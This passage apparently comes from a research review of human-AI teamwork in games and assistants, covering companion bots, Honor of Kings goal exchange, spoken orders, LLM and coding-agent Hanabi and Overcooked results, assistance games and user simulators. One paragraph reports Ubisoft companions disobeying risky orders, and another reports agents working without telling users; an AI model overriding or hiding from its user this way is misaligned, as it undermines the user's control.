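Midway through training, the Capture the Flag agents often followed their teammates, but later they mostly stopped. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the change to the agents learning to complement each other. Human players may still want a teammate who stays nearby.

Friedman, in *Desirable Behaviors for Companion Bots in First-Person Shooters*, tested two companion bots with 30 students, faculty and staff at Southwestern University. Each participant played two ten-minute matches of Unreal Tournament 2004 against two of the game's own bots, with a different teammate in each match. One teammate, Ethan, fought using a neural network that Friedman had evolved for combat. The other, Jude, was less skilled but followed hand-written rules for staying close to the player.

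Seventeen people preferred Ethan and 13 preferred Jude, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.58). Those who preferred Ethan tended to mention how well it scored and stayed alive, while those who preferred Jude mentioned its manner and the feeling of teamwork. Ethan made some players feel ignored, or as if their own play did not affect the game. Most players liked how Jude followed them and said they wished Ethan had done the same.

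Twenty people rated Ethan as more helpful and five chose Jude, even though Friedman had designed Jude to be the cooperative bot. Friedman concluded that "helpful" was too ambiguous, since a bot can help by winning the match or by supporting the player. The bots also differed in several ways at once. Jude charged straight at opponents, which players found too aggressive, so some may have disliked its fighting style more than its lack of skill. A bot that fought like Ethan and followed like Jude would help separate these effects.

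Some players reported that the bots had led them to enemies they had not noticed. According to Friedman, this was a coincidence. The players had inferred an intention that the bots did not have, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they understood an agent.

### Exchanging goals in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a battle arena in which two teams of five each try to destroy the crystal in the other's base. Tencent, which publishes the game, already had agents that fought better than the top 1 per cent of players. But people could not immediately understand the agents' plans, and training with a varied enough population would have taken enormous computing power. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead let people and agents tell each other their goals.

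Each message specifies a place, something to do there and a time limit, as in "come and kill the dragon". The place is one of 144 squares on the map. The time limit is always 20 seconds, because expert players completed about 80 per cent of such goals in that time. People send goals with the game's existing map signals, so they do not have to learn a new code.

Gao and colleagues trained the agents in three steps. First, a network learned from expert games to propose goals. For a given moment in a recorded game, the researchers treated the player's location and activity 20 seconds later as the player's goal.

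Next, another network learned to carry out these goals. It started from Tencent's existing agent and kept the usual rewards for playing well, but also earned a bonus at each step:

bonus = distance to the goal before the step − distance after it.

With a large enough bonus, the agent completed nearly every goal but won much less often, partly because it walked into danger. The researchers chose a bonus at which it completed 82 per cent of goals and still won about half its matches against the original agent.

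Finally, a selector learned to estimate the value of each goal, whether it came from a person or an agent, and to choose the best. The agent kept that goal for 20 seconds. If it accepted a person's goal, it went to the place the person had chosen but decided for itself what to do there.

Thirty experienced players took part in the human test, half ranked in the top 1 per cent and the rest in the top 30 per cent. They played with three kinds of agent without knowing which was which: silent agents that followed only their own goals, agents that chose at random among the available goals, and agents with the selector. The agents could exchange goals with people but not with each other, and the opponents were always five silent agents. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to bring them closer to those of good players.

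| Share of matches won | Silent agents | Random choice of goal | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player and four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player and four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players and three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players and two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Agents with the selector won 10 to 14 percentage points more often than silent ones. The number of agents on the team had a larger effect. With the selector, the win rate fell from 54 to 18 per cent when the team had three top human players instead of one, in place of agents, so winning still depended largely on the agents' individual skill.

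The random agents' ratings show that responding to commands is not enough to make a good teammate. Players rated these agents slightly better than silent agents for responding to commands but much worse overall, at about 1.3 out of 5 compared with 2.6. Players apparently preferred a teammate that ignored them to one that followed bad suggestions. Agents with the selector averaged about 4.4 overall.

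People were also selective. Top players took up 79 per cent of the goals proposed by agents with the selector, 75 per cent of those proposed by other top players and 36 per cent of those proposed by random agents. The agents with the selector took up 73 per cent of the goals proposed by top players and 61 per cent of those proposed by the other players.

The silent agents neither received goals nor sent them, so the test can't separate the benefit of following people's goals from the benefit of sending goals to people. A fourth kind of agent, which could receive goals but not send them, would have helped to separate the two.

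Later work on the same game focused more on what the human player wants. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes agents that first learn how well people would achieve their own goals with an ordinary, self-centred agent. The agents then receive extra reward for helping people do better than that, while keeping their original abilities. In human tests, players achieved more of their goals with these agents and preferred them.

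### Spoken orders

Players cannot use map signals to give an order like "take cover behind that tree". *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that lets players speak to their companions in Arena Breakout: Infinite, another Tencent shooter. The name stands for "FPS AI Companion who Understands Language".

The system turns speech into text. A small language model then splits the text into commands, identifies the action and target of each, and estimates how confident it is. For example, "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot" contains one order for the companion and one statement about the player. If the small model is confident, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, the system passes the text to a larger model, which writes a short program from ready-made functions such as "move to" and "open door".

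This works only if the small model recognises when it is out of its depth. Wei and colleagues therefore trained it on commands that it could not handle, with an extra penalty of

log C − entropy of its answer,

where C is the number of possible categories. The penalty is zero when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the categories, and grows as it commits to one.

To find the object the player means, the system compares the player's description with labels and pictures of objects in the game. It then takes distance and direction into account, so that it does not match "the red truck in front" to a truck behind the player. The companion carries out the order and replies aloud.

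Wei and colleagues tested the system on 2,550 commands from 100 game sessions. It chose the correct action for 87.2 per cent of them and took about 613 milliseconds to respond. A version that used the larger model for everything was slightly more accurate, at 89.2 per cent, but could handle less than a quarter as many commands per second.

Wei and colleagues then asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with random human teammates, companions controlled from a menu of commands, and playing alone. Players preferred F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates for overall enjoyment and help with winning. They also favoured F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, carrying out commands and efficient teamwork. But the researchers had selected people who had already used F.A.C.U.L., so the companions were familiar partners. People who disliked the system may also have been less likely to keep using it. The study collected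 preferences, which do not show whether the companions helped players win more matches.

Ubisoft's Teammates, a research demo from November 2025, offers some evidence about first-time users. The player gives spoken orders to two robot companions, Sofia and Pablo, which combine conventional game AI with a language model. In *The future of gaming, or ‘just a tool’?*, Scullion (2025) described directing both through a fight while unarmed. They took cover where Scullion asked, and Pablo waited for the order to fire.

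GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025) describes a less smooth session, in which some replies took a couple of seconds and a separate assistant, Jaspar, explained how to use health packs that did not exist. Ubisoft also let a select group of players try the demo and added AI-generated achievements in response to their feedback. These playtests show that newcomers can direct such companions by voice, but they do not measure how well the teams performed.

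### Obeying an order and showing an intention

A companion can obey every order without making its own plans clearer to the player. When a player tells Sofia to stand on a switch and Sofia does it, the player can predict the move only because they ordered it.

Replies can still help, because the companion may have misunderstood. F.A.C.U.L. gets about one command in eight wrong, and an answer such as "Copy that" does not reveal what it thinks the player said. Restating the order in different words is more useful because it gives the player a chance to correct a mistake. When Scullion asked Sofia to annoy the guards so that Pablo could flank them, Sofia answered, "I'll go and cause a big ruckus to distract them."

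A clear reply matters even more when a companion can refuse an order. GamesBeat reports that Sofia and Pablo freely disobeyed orders that put them at risk. This could make them better teammates, but a player who does not know they have refused may run into the open expecting covering fire.

The agents in Honor of Kings proposed goals without being asked. Each agent kept its chosen goal for 20 seconds, which gave people time to respond. The Overcooked agent that announced its subtasks could change them at every step, so its messages were harder to use.

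The response rates in Honor of Kings measure whether people considered a proposal worth following. They do not measure whether people knew what the agent would do, since it could propose one goal and then accept a better one from a person. Researchers could check how often agents follow their own proposals by comparing each proposal with where the agent went next, much as Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Cicero's promises with its orders.

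## Language models and coding agents as partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

Most of the Hanabi and Overcooked agents described so far learned by playing or by imitating records of play. A large language model starts with a great deal of written human knowledge, and a user can explain a convention to it in words. Researchers have tried these models as partners either by asking them for every move or by having them write a program that then plays without them.

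### A benchmark built from human games

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* introduced a Hanabi benchmark, AH2AC2 for short, in which any developer can test an agent with the same human proxies.

The researchers built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, where the players drew on the H-Group conventions. They first trained networks to imitate these players, but the networks played badly in unfamiliar positions. In games with copies of themselves, the two-player networks lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in 11 to 18 per cent of games. The three-player networks did so in at least 66 per cent.

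The researchers then improved the imitators through self-play, using training that minimises

(1 − λ) × (self-play loss) + λ × D(imitator, proxy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets how closely the proxy must follow the imitator. This resembles human-regularised play in Diplomacy, but with the two policies the other way round in D. The penalty is therefore largest when the proxy stops making moves that people often make. The finished proxies scored zero in less than half a per cent of games, although they predicted human moves slightly less accurately than the imitators did.

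Developers register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the researchers' server so that nobody can train on them. Developers may train on 3,079 human games released by the researchers. The two-player games in this set averaged 23.37 points and none scored below 13, so the proxies probably play more like strong members of one community than like beginners.

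The table gives the first average scores with the proxies. The imitators in it learned only from the released games.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Agent trained to play with an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitator improved through self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
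| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitator | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning did best with two players and used no human games. Human data can still help if there is enough of it. An agent trained with an imitator of the full collection of human games averaged 22.59, about the same as the proxies scored with each other. However, that agent had an unfair advantage because the proxies had learned from the same games.

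DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, did best with three players, but it played only 100 games and was not compared with an off-belief agent. With two players, giving it a description of the conventions nearly doubled its average score, but it still scored zero in at least half of its games.

### Seventeen language models at the table

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, most from 2025, in Hanabi teams made up of two to five copies of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size. The simplest prompt listed the visible cards and what hints had directly revealed. A richer prompt added a list of what each hidden card could still be, advice on strategy and a request to work out probabilities. In a third version, the models had to work out for themselves what each hidden card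 could be and keep notes from turn to turn.

Models trained to reason before answering generally averaged more than 13 points, and the best reached about 15 to 18. The other models averaged less than 10, and nearly all of them scored lower with the richer prompt. Four of the best models also played while keeping their own notes, and they scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than with the richer prompt. Some of their weakness in Hanabi therefore came from losing track of the cards rather than from misunderstanding a partner.

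Teams kept their points after losing all three lives, so these scores are higher than the published rules would allow. That may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games here but only 5.43 with the human proxies. It was also playing with a copy of itself in the higher-scoring games.

Ramesh and colleagues tested mixed teams by adding one copy of Grok-3-mini to teams of o4-mini. All-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 points and all-o4-mini teams 11.3. The mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than the all-o4-mini teams, whereas mixing separately trained self-play agents usually lowers scores severely. This result is encouraging, but it involves only one pair of models, and players scoring at this level may use few conventions that could clash.

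A model's habits also depended on the prompt. With the simplest prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team was out of hint tokens, but with the richer one it discarded more often. A partner who had learned its habits under one prompt could therefore mispredict its moves under another.

### When each model's code seems natural

A low Hanabi score can come from poor memory, planning or coordination. Hayler and colleagues used nine small games to try to isolate coordination. Some models chose each move from a written description of the game, while others wrote a complete program in one pass, without running it. In the prompts, the researchers explained that the partner would be developed independently and asked for play that would score well with it.

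In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the lamp was inherently better, then chose "on" for cat because that seemed usual. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog, which it called the natural convention, so the pair lost 10 points. Removing the barrier would have earned them 5, but the models tended to avoid spending points on it.

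Models that wrote programs often relied on the order of words. Some paired "cat" with "on" because they listed both first. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Alphabetical order would change in translation, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The researchers also asked models for the same decision 100 times. Several, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned on the lamp regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the barrier fell from about 75 per cent to about 5 per cent, and as Alice it now turned on the lamp for both animals. This suggests that it had no stable idea of the natural code, since two copies should have been able to use one.

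Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played safely by removing the barrier as Alice and declining to guess from the lamp as Bob. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The wording of a game can create a coordination problem that its payoffs alone would not. In one game, a lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, while a different lever had a big red arrow on it. Partners can use either cue to coordinate if both use the same one, but Claude Opus 4.5's programs followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's chose the lever worth more.

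The same sensitivity to meaning can help in a game where one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Models choosing their own moves matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used similar reasoning. Programs written in one pass did badly because they fell back on alphabetical order or the positions of the cards.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

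Hayler and colleagues then gave both partners a short written statement of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It serves as the general rule that designers may agree on in formal zero-shot coordination. Under the first statement, models had to reject any plan based on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could be replaced by an equivalent one or a division of roles that could be reversed.

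With this statement, Grok 4.1 Fast's average with a copy of itself in Cat and Dog rose from −0.75 to 5.00, and GPT-5.2's rose from 4.50 to 5.00. Both models now removed the barrier every time. The statement reduced serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2.

The statement also discouraged conventions that would have helped. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, partners can settle on a code early and earn up to 100 points. Grok averaged 95.8 points without the statement and exactly 50 with it, because it then took the safe 5 points in every round. In another game, two players had to cross a fragile bridge without both staying on it for too long. The statement led some pairs to wait for each other indefinitely, since either player could have gone first.

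An automated search produced a shorter statement, under which a player should prefer actions that make sense under several of the partner's possible interpretations. It worked better than the first statement when Grok chose its own moves. Written principles helped less when models wrote programs. The first statement narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games, and the programs changed in response to it but often failed to handle unusual situations.

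### Programs that coding agents test and revise

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* describes much better results with newer models that could test their work. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a policy, run it with copies of itself, study the results and revise it. The agent had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the partners its policy would later play with. The finished policy played without further help from the model.

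The researchers had each model write six programs, each from differently worded instructions, then paired the programs with one another. The table compares the programs' average scores in OvercookedV2 with the best cross-play score from any earlier method.

| OvercookedV2 layout | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe button, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
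| Feedback after delivery, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Feedback after delivery, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

The largest gains came in the feedback layouts, where cooks must work out signals during the game. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs signals the recipe to its partner by placing markers on counters. If the partner leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts with the wrong ingredient, the program tries a different arrangement, up to four times. Another program, written for the cook who cannot see the recipe, starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's movements and revises their probabilities after deliveries.

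The coding agents also led in Yokai, where players look at face-down cards and move them into groups of the same colour. In the easiest version, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 points with one another, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. When players had to remember the cards they had seen, no earlier method averaged more than 0.3. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9, above the 5.7 that pairs of people averaged in 25 games.

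Programs written by different models also worked together, so the results do not depend on one model's quirks. The best combination was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Giving an agent the conventions in words

In Hanabi, the researchers gave some coding agents a written guide to Level 1 of the H-Group conventions, the basic set. Under these rules, a hint tells a player either to play a card or to save one from being discarded. When a hint covers several cards, the rules determine which one it is mainly about. Suppose the stacks have reached red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and Alice points out a single 4 in Bob's hand. Taken literally, the hint allows a 4 of any colour. If Bob reads it as an instruction to play the card, the card must be red, green or blue, because only those stacks are ready for a 4.

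The researchers tested the agents with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by members of the Hanabi community and set to follow the same Level 1 rules. They also tested them with the AH2AC2 proxies. The scores below are from two-player games, and a team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Agent | Other runs of the same method | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
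| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

A good score with one human-like partner does not guarantee a good score with another. The off-belief agent and Claude Fable 5.1 without the guide did about equally well with the human proxies, but the off-belief agent did very badly with the bot, probably because the bot applies its rules strictly and treats a hint meant only to inform as an instruction to play. The proxies may be more forgiving because they learned from people with varied styles and their networks can account for a partner's earlier moves.

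With the guide, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 20.25 with the bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. The guide did not clearly help any of the strongest models with the human proxies, however, and Claude Fable 5.1's average fell by about a point. Players on hanab.live combine the basic rules with more advanced techniques, so a program that expects only Level 1 play may misread some of their hints. (Differences of a point or so between studies mean little, since the original AH2AC2 tests gave off-belief learning 21.04.)

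The guide also let the programs use the finesse, in which a player acts on a hint given to someone else. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 43 per cent of suitable situations when they had the guide and almost never without it. About three-quarters of these attempts succeeded. This added little to the score because suitable situations came up on fewer than one turn in 200, but it shows that the programs could use a fairly subtle human convention.

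Weaker models could not turn the guide into working programs. GPT-5.6 Luna's average score when its program played with a copy of itself fell from 13.82 without the guide to 1.54 with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 16.76 to 11.40.

### Combining a written program with self-play

Even the best programs scored about three points less with one another than specialised Hanabi agents do. The researchers suspected that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of moves implies. A neural network can learn this from an enormous number of games, but has no direct way to learn conventions from a text. Their hybrid method trains a network through self-play while encouraging it to copy the program. Training minimises

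self-play loss + λ × average of [−log π(a)],

where a is the move the program would make in the current position, π(a) is the probability the network gives that move, and λ is 0.2. If the network gives the program's move a probability of one half, the second term adds about 0.14. At one in a hundred, it adds 0.92. The network can still depart from the program when another move is valuable enough, much as Diplodocus can depart from human play. The difference is that the habits to imitate come from a written guide, so the method needs no records of human games.

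When paired with each other, the hybrids scored almost as high as the best specialised agents. They scored higher than any other agent in the study when paired with the proxies or with the bot, and they even did better with the bot than the bot does with itself. The conventions leave many choices open, and self-play apparently taught the networks to make those choices better.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

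Two researchers worked on both studies, and the later study was meant to revisit the earlier result. Better models explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. When GPT-6 Astra wrote its programs in one pass, the method used in the earlier study, the programs still beat the best specially trained agents in nine of ten games and layouts.

Revision also helped, with revised programs scoring higher in cross-play than one-pass programs in 25 of 30 comparisons across three models and ten environments. GPT-5.6 Sol's average in the simple feedback layout rose from 69 to 155. First drafts written with the file-editing tools alone beat one-pass programs in only eight comparisons, so the agents evidently needed to see how their programs performed.

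The tasks also differed, since the coding-agent study did not include Cat and Dog. Its recipe-button layouts pose a similar choice between sending a signal with no penalty and accepting a penalty to reveal a fact, but a misunderstanding there loses one dish in a long game, and the cooks can recover. In Cat and Dog, the first wrong guess ends the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much this can matter. The model seldom removed the barrier when choosing moves in Cat and Dog, yet its one-pass programs averaged 130 when paired with one another in the simple button layout, nearly as high as GPT-6 Astra's revised programs.

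The instructions may also have contributed. They included a warning to coding agents against private conventions that work only with a copy of the same policy, similar to the principle Hayler and colleagues had to add to their prompts. When told to maximize self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, so they could evidently produce private codes when these were useful. No experiment removed only the warning, so its separate effect is unknown.

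### What the models already knew

Language models may have read about these games, and even about their solutions, during training. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* therefore reports a quiz of four models. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 layouts or describe the problems they pose, but its programs beat every earlier method in all six. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but none of the four models could draw any layout exactly.

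A model might use text that it cannot recall in a quiz, so a newly created kitchen is a better test. In two such layouts, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points with one another, while agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 31 and 36. Memorised solutions cannot explain that result, although general knowledge of Overcooked may have helped.

The models knew the Hanabi conventions. They earned between 83 and 89 per cent of the marks for describing Level 1 rules, but only 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to examples. This knowledge may be why Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the bot before it had the guide. Prior knowledge would be a flaw in a test of reasoning from scratch, but it is less of a problem in a partner for people, who also bring shared knowledge to a game with a stranger. The more serious concern is that models trained on similar text may share assumptions that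 people do not.

None of these four studies paired an agent with a person. Unlike a proxy, a person may get annoyed when their hints have no effect, and unlike the Will-Hanabi bot, a person may forget a rule or make one up. Tests with AH2AC2 or the bot also could not detect a preference like the one people showed for SmartBot in the Lincoln Laboratory trial. Researchers could test the hybrids with people who know the Level 1 rules and people who don't, and ask both groups during the game what they think each hint means.

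## How far the findings carry over to assistants and agents

Chatbots and coding agents also work with people they have never met, so research on game partners could help developers build and test these systems. The main difficulty in applying it is that a user's request often describes only part of what the user wants, and there may be no score, whereas a game comes with both a goal and a score.

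### How a user differs from a game partner

| | Hanabi and Overcooked | Diplomacy | Assistant and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the goal? | Everyone | Everyone | The user, sometimes only vaguely |
| What counts as success? | The score | Supply centres | What the user needed, which may be hard to check |
| How many actions are possible? | At most 20 per turn in two-player Hanabi, six in Overcooked | A vast number of combinations of orders | Any message, and anything the assistant's tools allow |
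| Can the parties talk? | Only through Hanabi's hints | Only in the version with messages | Yes |
| Do interests conflict? | No | Yes | Sometimes |

Being able to talk makes an assistant's job easier because it can ask a user what they meant, which a Hanabi player can't do after a hint. Language models can already write almost any message or program, so the range of possible actions matters less than it once did, but a test can cover only a tiny part of what they might do.

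The interests of AI assistants and agents usually conflict with their users' much less than players' interests do in Diplomacy. But some conflict remains. For example, an airline's customer-service agent has to follow the refund policy even when the customer wants an exception.

### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other researchers defined a game in which only one player knows the goal. It is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

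R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts out knowing only how likely each possible θ is. The pair tries to maximise

average of [first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because both players receive the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither needs a separate reward for doing so.

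Hanabi has hidden information, but both players know that playing a red 3 on a red 2 earns a point. In an assistance game, the robot may see everything on the table and still not know which move earns the point. Games with a known, shared score don't require agents to find this out.

The person also needs to know what the robot has understood. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best action generally depends on the robot's current beliefs about the goal. Someone who thinks an assistant has understood will stop explaining, so a misunderstanding the person can't see is likely to last.

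The theory has some of the same weaknesses as zero-shot coordination. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides one learning algorithm for the assistant and one for the human in a repeated version of the game, but real users don't follow an algorithm. The original definition also treats θ as fixed, whereas people often work out what they want only after seeing a first draft.

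It also has only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. If the robot tries to maximise their total benefit, each person may gain by misleading it about what they want. In one version, people show their preferences by choosing between options themselves, and the paper examines how far having to take a worse option discourages them from misleading the robot.

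### Acting or asking: one ambiguous request

Suppose the owner of an online shop, whose database stores prices to four decimals, tells a coding assistant, "Round the prices to two decimals." The owner may want to change only the prices customers see or to overwrite the stored ones.

Suppose an assistant can either guess what its owner wants or ask. A right guess saves the owner 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. Asking always settles the matter but interrupts the owner for 5 minutes, so it saves 5. These are the payoffs in Hu and colleagues' Cat and Dog game. With them, the assistant should act without asking only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. Guessing saves 2 minutes on average at 60 per cent, which is worse than asking, and 8 minutes at 90 per cent, which is better.

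The threshold for acting without asking depends on how quickly the owner can answer and how much time a wrong guess would waste. If the owner is already looking at the chat and can answer in one minute, it rises to 95 per cent. If changing the display by mistake wastes only 2 minutes, the threshold for doing so is about 58 per cent. If overwriting the stored prices by mistake wastes an hour, the threshold is about 93 per cent. An assistant that is 60 per cent sure of its guess should therefore go ahead if it thinks the owner means the display, but ask if it thinks the owner means the database.

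A badly worded question can be worse than none. If the assistant asks about "precision at the persistence layer", the owner may give an answer that makes the assistant only 80 per cent sure. Guessing then saves 6 minutes on average, but the question took 5, so the net saving is 1 minute. If the assistant had guessed without asking, when it was 60 per cent sure, it would have saved 2 minutes on average.

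The calculation still needs a reliable estimate of how likely the assistant is to be right. If an assistant is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time, it will act when it should ask. The harm from a mistake is also hard to estimate, because the owner may not notice the mistake for weeks, whereas players in the Cat and Dog game find out immediately that a guess was wrong.

*ClarEval* (2026) tests how well coding agents handle ambiguous requests by rewriting clear programming problems in vague terms. Because its instructions require agents to ask when a request is ambiguous, it is better suited to testing whether they can find out what is missing than whether they can judge when a question is worth the interruption.

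### A building assistant that has to infer the goal

Earlier assistance games had at most a couple of dozen possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a far larger one in the block-building game Minecraft. Only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of the finished house. There are more than 10^400 possible houses and over 20,000 possible actions. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

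An assistant trained with a standard learning method did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to stop building. AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan.

Training required a simulated person, and the best one used piKL, the method from Diplomacy that balances an action's value against human habits. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models. Models trained only to build well were much faster than people but predicted people's actions poorly. The best model trained only to imitate people predicted their actions well but finished only 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95 per cent. The chosen piKL model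 finished 91 per cent and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation model did.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the human player averaged 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

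This is good evidence that an agent can work out a stranger's goal by watching, at least when the goal is exact and the person can see it on the screen. It is weaker evidence of how the method compares with the usual ways of training assistants, because the imitator had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from and the researchers did not test training on human ratings, which most chatbots receive.

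Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models. Messages would be the actions, a hidden task description or set of software tests would be the goal, and another model would play the user. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed. But the tests would have to capture what the user wants, and the simulated user would have to behave like a real one.

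### Sharing a document or a phone problem

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on ordinary office work. A person and an agent share a workspace where either can act or send a message at any time. Together they plan a trip, write a paper's literature review, or analyse a table of data.

Ninety-nine people took part in 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. They preferred the joint result to the work of an agent acting alone in 86 per cent of travel plans, 74 per cent of data analyses and 66 per cent of research reviews. But people changed the work directly in between 21 and 32 per cent of their actions, so some of the improvement was their own. The trial had no condition in which people worked alone, so it can't show whether the agent helped them.

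Every team with a real user finished the task, but the agent often communicated badly. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of sessions, such as working without telling the user or giving a poor summary afterwards. In 40 per cent, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. With simulated users, many teams ran out of steps before finishing. Shao and colleagues attribute the real users' perfect record to their making sure the task got done, much as human players made up for weak partners in Overcooked.

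In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is for an agent to guide someone else. In their telecom tasks, an agent has to fix a customer's phone service, but only the customer can use the phone, for example to turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the customer. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower than when it controlled everything itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The agents working alone also received a summary of the problem, so the gap includes the difficulty of finding out what was wrong.

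GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the telecom tasks in 2025, while *XYEval* (2026) reports 97.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so guiding this simulated customer is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. But Barres and colleagues deliberately made the customer easy to predict by limiting what it could do and having it respond to the agent's requests. A real customer might press the wrong button and not mention it.

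### Simulated users and real ones

In these tests, a simulated user stands in for a real person, as a human proxy does in Hanabi. Scores depend on the choice of simulator. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air solved 57.0 per cent of τ²-Bench's retail tasks with one version of Claude Sonnet as the customer and 80.7 per cent with another. Comparisons between agents varied less, and the four models tested on telecom tasks ranked in the same order with all three simulators.

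Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulators with people directly. They had 451 people play the customer in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in both cases, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators.

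The simulators were easier to serve than people. They were more polite, complained less and gave more details at once. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

The benchmark's scores also differed from the people's judgements. The people considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The benchmark checks whether the final database matches one expected result, so it can miss other acceptable solutions. But a customer may also leave satisfied without knowing that the agent made a mistake, so neither measure is perfect.

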